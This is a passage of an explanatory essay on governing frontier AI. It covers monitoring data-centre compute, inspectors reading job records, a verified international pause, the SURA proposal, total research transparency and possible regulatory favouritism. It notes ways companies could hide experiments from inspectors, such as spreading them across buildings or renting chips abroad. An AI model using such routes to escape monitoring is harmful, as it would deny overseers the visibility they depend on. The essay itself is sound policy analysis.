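Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says the huge scale of AI's computing infrastructure complicates monitoring. The scale also helps, since a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but it is harder to know what the chips inside are doing. An AI that does research is a finished model producing text, so from outside its work looks much like serving a customer. A company could also move its experiments among many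 buildings or rent chips abroad. OpenAI moved most of one model's lost reinforcement-learning work to other models within a week, so a monthly inspection would miss a lot.

Inspectors would therefore need records of individual jobs, which would expose customers' private business and give thieves a new way to reach the weights. A power to pause jobs could also do damage if misused, because hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centers. Of all these measures, this one needs the most preparation and would be the most useful if a company refused to cooperate.

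### A verified pause

A pause would go further than any of these rules by stopping frontier work altogether. In June, Anthropic wrote that having the option would be good for the world, and that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Under its demanding conditions, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. If companies agreed only to stop "when models become dangerous", each could wait for another to admit that its model was dangerous.

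Anthropic compares verifying a pause in AI development to arms control and finds it harder. Verification requires each side to be confident that nobody is cheating, which is a higher standard than detecting a violation. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it runs on have many innocent uses. Anyone who continues in secret while the others pause may take the lead. The treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles from the American and Soviet arsenals shows that verification can work, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

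One company could pause tomorrow, but Anthropic says this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company leads without creating the wider discussion that is missing. If the leader is two months ahead of an equally fast rival and pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only two months, because the rival then catches up and continues at the same pace. The pause would achieve more only if it persuaded others.

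Some people think it would. Häggström supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Scott Alexander has written against the idea, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have answered him. The direct delay can't be much longer than the leader's head start, so the case for SURA depends mostly on raising awareness. If a company as valuable as Anthropic stopped work out of fear, it might well shock governments into acting, but it might also let a less careful company take the lead while they argued. No leading company has tried it, so there is little evidence either way.

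Anthropic's position has become less clear. In his November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A verified international pause would bind those states too, so only his second and third reasons count against one. He wants pacing, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This doesn't strictly contradict the June statement, but a government would be unwise to assume that Anthropic would readily agree to a full stop.

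The AI Futures Project has proposed a more radical way to check compliance. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and rely on "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see nearly anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that researcher could run. Each side could then object to research it found frightening and negotiate a ban.

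This is the opposite of what Anthropic did with METR's evidence, yet both policies can make sense. Shared findings help every developer go faster if nothing limits the pace. Once there is an enforceable limit, developers can't use the findings to race, and openness shows whether they are complying. The order matters because a country that opened its research before the limits held would give away its methods and get nothing in return. Openness also wouldn't reveal a secret laboratory, so the plan would still need a way to find hidden chips.

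### Who might gain from the rules

The companies asking for rules would also profit from some of them. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, asked whether the June warning was marketing. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to build its own successor does make the product look impressive. A slowdown that binds everyone also tends to preserve companies' current positions, and Amodei presents it partly as a way for companies to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the company's 14-day wait, so investors apparently didn't expect the wait to hurt the company.

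This is a reason to examine the details, but the danger may still be real. Some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic more than most companies. A waiting period would slow the company with the best model the most, and rules confined to the frontier would exempt start-ups. A useful test is whether a company accepts rules that put it at a disadvantage, even when its rivals gain. Anthropic does less well on disclosure, since it supports outside evaluation but keeps control of the evidence.

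Rivals may also cheat or refuse to join. An American law wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, and a company could move some of its research to a country with weaker rules. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China for this reason, along with an attempt at international coordination. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait for every generation of models could therefore use up the whole lead in a few generations if China didn't slow down. But few organisations have enough chips to compete at the frontier, so an agreement would need to include only those few. Even rules that applied only in America would reveal what was happening in the companies that are probably furthest ahead.

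American companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That support would give officials considerable power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The government could delay one company's safety check for months and approve another's in a week, or pause a critic's computing jobs in a data centre. It would have a strong motive to do so if it expected the favoured company to share its best models with the army and the intelligence services.

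Confidential reporting would make such favouritism harder to notice, because only the company and the government would know why a check had taken so long. Publishing the thresholds, the length of each check and the reasons for each decision would help, as would letting companies appeal to a court, and neither step would require anyone to reveal a training method.
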